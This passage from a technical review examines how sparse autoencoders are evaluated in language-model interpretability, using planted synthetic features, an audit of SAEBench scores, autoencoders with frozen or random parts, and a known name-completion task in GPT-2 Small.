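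The probing comparison also differs slightly between the two settings. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the latents of language-model autoencoders and found that they did worse than probes trained on the raw activations. On SynthSAEBench, the autoencoder's score comes from single latents, without any supervised training.

The benchmark results suggested that Matching Pursuit's advantage in reconstruction comes from overlap between features. If that is also true in language models, the advantage should shrink as models get wider, which researchers could test.

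A direct test of transfer is to improve a design on synthetic data and then try it on a language model. Claude's changes to the Matryoshka autoencoder worked well on SynthSAEBench but have so far shown no clear benefit on language models.

### Checking the usual scores against planted features

Planted features can also test the scores that researchers use on language models. In May 2026, David Chanin published an audit of six such scores from SAEBench, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. Three of them can run on synthetic activations:

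- Sparse probing, described in the previous section, reports the accuracy of a classifier that uses only a few latents.
- Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts from a classifier trained on biased data, for example data in which all doctors are male. It deletes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) trains a classifier for each of four professions and deletes the latents that matter most to one of them. The score is the accuracy that this classifier loses minus the average loss of the other three.

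Chanin built versions of these tasks that use planted features instead of professions and genders. Some probing tasks test for a single feature. Others test for a combination, such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098 are both active", because a human concept may correspond to several features. The audit covered 35 trained autoencoders and an oracle, the perfect 4,096-latent dictionary described earlier.

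The table shows how well each score's ranking of the trained autoencoders agrees with their ranking by MCC (direction) and F1 (firing). A rank correlation of 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones. For 35 unrelated pairs of values, the correlation would typically be within 0.2 of zero.

| Score | Latents used or deleted | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
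| Probing, single features | 1 | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Probing, single features | 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Probing, combinations | 1 | +0.48 | +0.47 |
| Probing, combinations | 16 | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| SCR | 10 (standard) | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR | 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP | 10 (standard) | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |

Chanin counts a score as successful if it tracks either MCC or F1, which is too generous. MCC tends to rise with L0 while F1 falls, so a score that simply rose with L0 could correlate positively with MCC and negatively with F1. TPP shows this pattern when it deletes 500 latents. Sparse probing on combinations correlates positively with both, so L0 alone is unlikely to explain its success.

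Even sparse probing is poor at distinguishing between good dictionaries. With 16 latents, nearly every trained autoencoder detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although the autoencoders' MCC varied widely.

At its standard setting, SCR ranked the perfect oracle below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. This may be because the oracle has exactly one latent for each feature it covers, so deleting ten latents to remove one feature also removes other features that the classifier needs, and deleting 500 does more damage. A dictionary that spreads the feature over many latents would lose less.

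Chanin repeated the test on three variants of SynthSAEBench, and SCR's correlation with MCC at the standard setting ranged from −0.10 to +0.90. He takes this range as further evidence against the score, but each variant had only five trained autoencoders. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of five items has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a wide range is not surprising.

The results for large deletions are better supported because a check on a real model is consistent with them. Chanin saved four autoencoders for Gemma-2-2b at many points during training. When Chanin deleted 500 latents, both SCR and TPP got worse as training went on, so an early version would score better than the finished one. Chanin recommends against using either score.

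### Autoencoders with random parts

Planted activations can't test scores that depend on real text, such as how well a written description of a latent predicts its firing. Korznikov and colleagues instead tested these scores by applying them to autoencoders that could not learn properly. They trained normal autoencoders and three restricted versions on language-model activations:

- With a frozen decoder, the decoder directions keep their random starting values and only the encoder learns.
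- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- With a frozen encoder, the encoder weights stay random, and the autoencoder learns only its thresholds and decoder.

If the usual scores measured learned features, normally trained autoencoders should score much higher than restricted ones. In the main comparison, restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on interpretability (normal ones scored 0.90), 0.69 on probing (0.72) and 0.73 on editing (0.72). The editing test measures, for example, whether the model can be made to place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

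These figures come from different restricted versions. No single one kept up on everything, as the results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b show:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
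| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Normally trained autoencoders did significantly better than the restricted versions in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing, across three layers and two designs. The gaps are often small, but they make it an overstatement to say that the restricted versions "match" normal ones.

Freezing the decoder is also a weak test of probing and interpretability, because both scores depend only on when latents fire, which the encoder determines. In Chanin's audit, shuffling the decoder directions of a Gemma autoencoder left its interpretability score at 0.79. Freezing the encoder is a fairer control for these scores, and it did worse, with only about 30% of latents scoring above 0.7 for interpretability, where guessing would score 0.5.

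The soft-frozen decoder can still learn a lot. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within the allowed range of any starting direction. That rules out an exact match, but a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with any feature perpendicular to that value. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only 0.02. Tightening the limit to a cosine of 0.95 lowered the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64.

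The editing score also has a high baseline. It averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, even the normal autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53, which left little room for the restricted versions to score much worse.

The experiment shows that a high score on these tests is poor evidence of learned features unless researchers also report a restricted autoencoder's score. Korznikov and colleagues present the experiment as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

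Other comparisons show more benefit from training. In Chanin's audit, a completely random autoencoder scored 0.74 on probing and 0.29 on editing, while a normal one with the same L0 scored 0.86 and 0.70. *SAE-Audit* (2026) tested whether single latents could detect attributes of clinical trials. The best latents had a mean F1 of 0.40, compared with 0.22 for random directions and 0.14 for neurons. But when classifiers were trained to predict whether a trial would be completed, the one using latents was only 1.8 percentage points more accurate than the one using random directions, a difference within the margin of error. Differences between dictionaries may therefore be easier to see in single latents than in classifiers that combine many.

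Gerasimov and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights could also get high interpretability scores, even though their latents did not reappear across training runs. They suggest using reappearance as a second check.

### A known task inside a language model

Researchers can also build a partial answer key for a real language model. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) did this for one task in GPT-2 Small. The model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier research had identified the attention heads the model uses for this task and three facts about the prompt that affect them: the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first.

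Makelov and colleagues built a supervised dictionary with one direction for each possible value of these attributes. To get the direction for "the other name is Mary", they averaged the activations over all prompts where this is true and subtracted the average over all prompts. A reconstruction adds three directions to the overall average:

$$\hat{x} = \bar{x} + u_{\text{other = Mary}} + u_{\text{repeated = John}} + u_{\text{order}}$$

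To change Mary to Anna, the researchers subtracted Mary's direction and added Anna's. They then compared the model's next-word prediction with the one it made when they inserted the activation from a prompt that really contained Anna. The two predictions matched for more than 80% of the edits where the comparison was informative. The supervised dictionary therefore captures what the model uses for this task, although other dictionaries might capture it equally well.

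They then trained L1 autoencoders on the same attention heads, some on prompts for this task and others on general web text. Both kinds had many latents that detected particular names or name orders, which matched the heads' known roles. Editing was less successful. The autoencoders trained on the task could change the name order and, to a small extent, the other name, but this took up to six latents, whereas a supervised edit replaces one direction with another. Those trained on web text often needed 32 or more, and sometimes an edit replaced nearly the whole reconstruction.

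Makelov and colleagues also tried a frozen decoder, two years before Korznikov. On their editing test, it did much worse than autoencoders trained normally on the same prompts. It did about as well as the autoencoders trained on web text, which reflects poorly on those autoencoders. This test separated frozen from learned directions better than Korznikov's did, possibly because it allowed only a few latents to change. In Korznikov's test, a trained mask chose which latents to change.

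The autoencoders also missed a feature that the model uses. One attention head reads both the repeated name and the other name, and removing either affects the model's answer about equally. Across a wide range of settings, the autoencoders found latents for many of the other names but few of the repeated names, whose directions were slightly shorter. When Makelov and colleagues shrank the directions for the other names inside the real activations, the autoencoders found more of the repeated names. The same thing happened on synthetic data with random directions of similar lengths. This is better evidence that the synthetic result transfers to the language model than a matching pattern alone, because the researchers changed the suspected cause in the language model too.

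Name order had the opposite problem. It has only two values, but the autoencoders often used ten or more latents for it, each covering a small set of prompts with no clear meaning. Makelov and colleagues reproduced this with two Gaussian clouds, a test much like one a reader had suggested to Conjecture in 2022. They showed that an autoencoder with enough randomly initialised latents can have a lower loss than one with a single latent per cloud.

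The study covered one task and one small model, and the researchers did not tune their autoencoders exhaustively. Better autoencoders might close some of the gap.

### What a tester may claim

| Testbed | If the dictionary fails | If it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Planted synthetic data | This design and these settings can miss linear features with such statistics | Training can find features with such statistics |
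| Trained toy model | It missed directions that the model stores, if the tester checked the weights | It can find directions that a small network arranged for itself |
| Formal language or hidden Markov process | The dictionary is at fault only if a probe and an edit show that the network uses the variable | Its latents track the variable; only an intervention can show that they affect the output |
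| Othello or chess model | It lacks latents for the listed properties, which may not be the model's own units | It contains much of the position, in single latents or in combinations |
| Language model, known task | It does worse than a dictionary that works for this task | It is useful for this task in this model |
| Language model, proxy scores only | If it scores no better than a restricted autoencoder, the score gives no evidence of learned features | If it scores clearly better, training has added something that the score measures |

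Recovery percentages don't transfer from one testbed to another. A dictionary that finds 43% of the planted features may find far more or far less of what a language model represents, because the percentage depends on feature frequencies, dictionary width and crosstalk. Rankings of designs transfer somewhat better, but the results for Matryoshka conflict, so a tester should reproduce a ranking at several widths and on more than one kind of data before relying on it.

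Explanations of the results from toy models and board games have the best chance of transferring to language models, because a tester can check them there. Before the test, the tester should state what effect they expect a suspected cause to have in the language model. They can then change that cause in the model's activations or compare models in which it differs, as Makelov and colleagues did with the lengths of the name directions.
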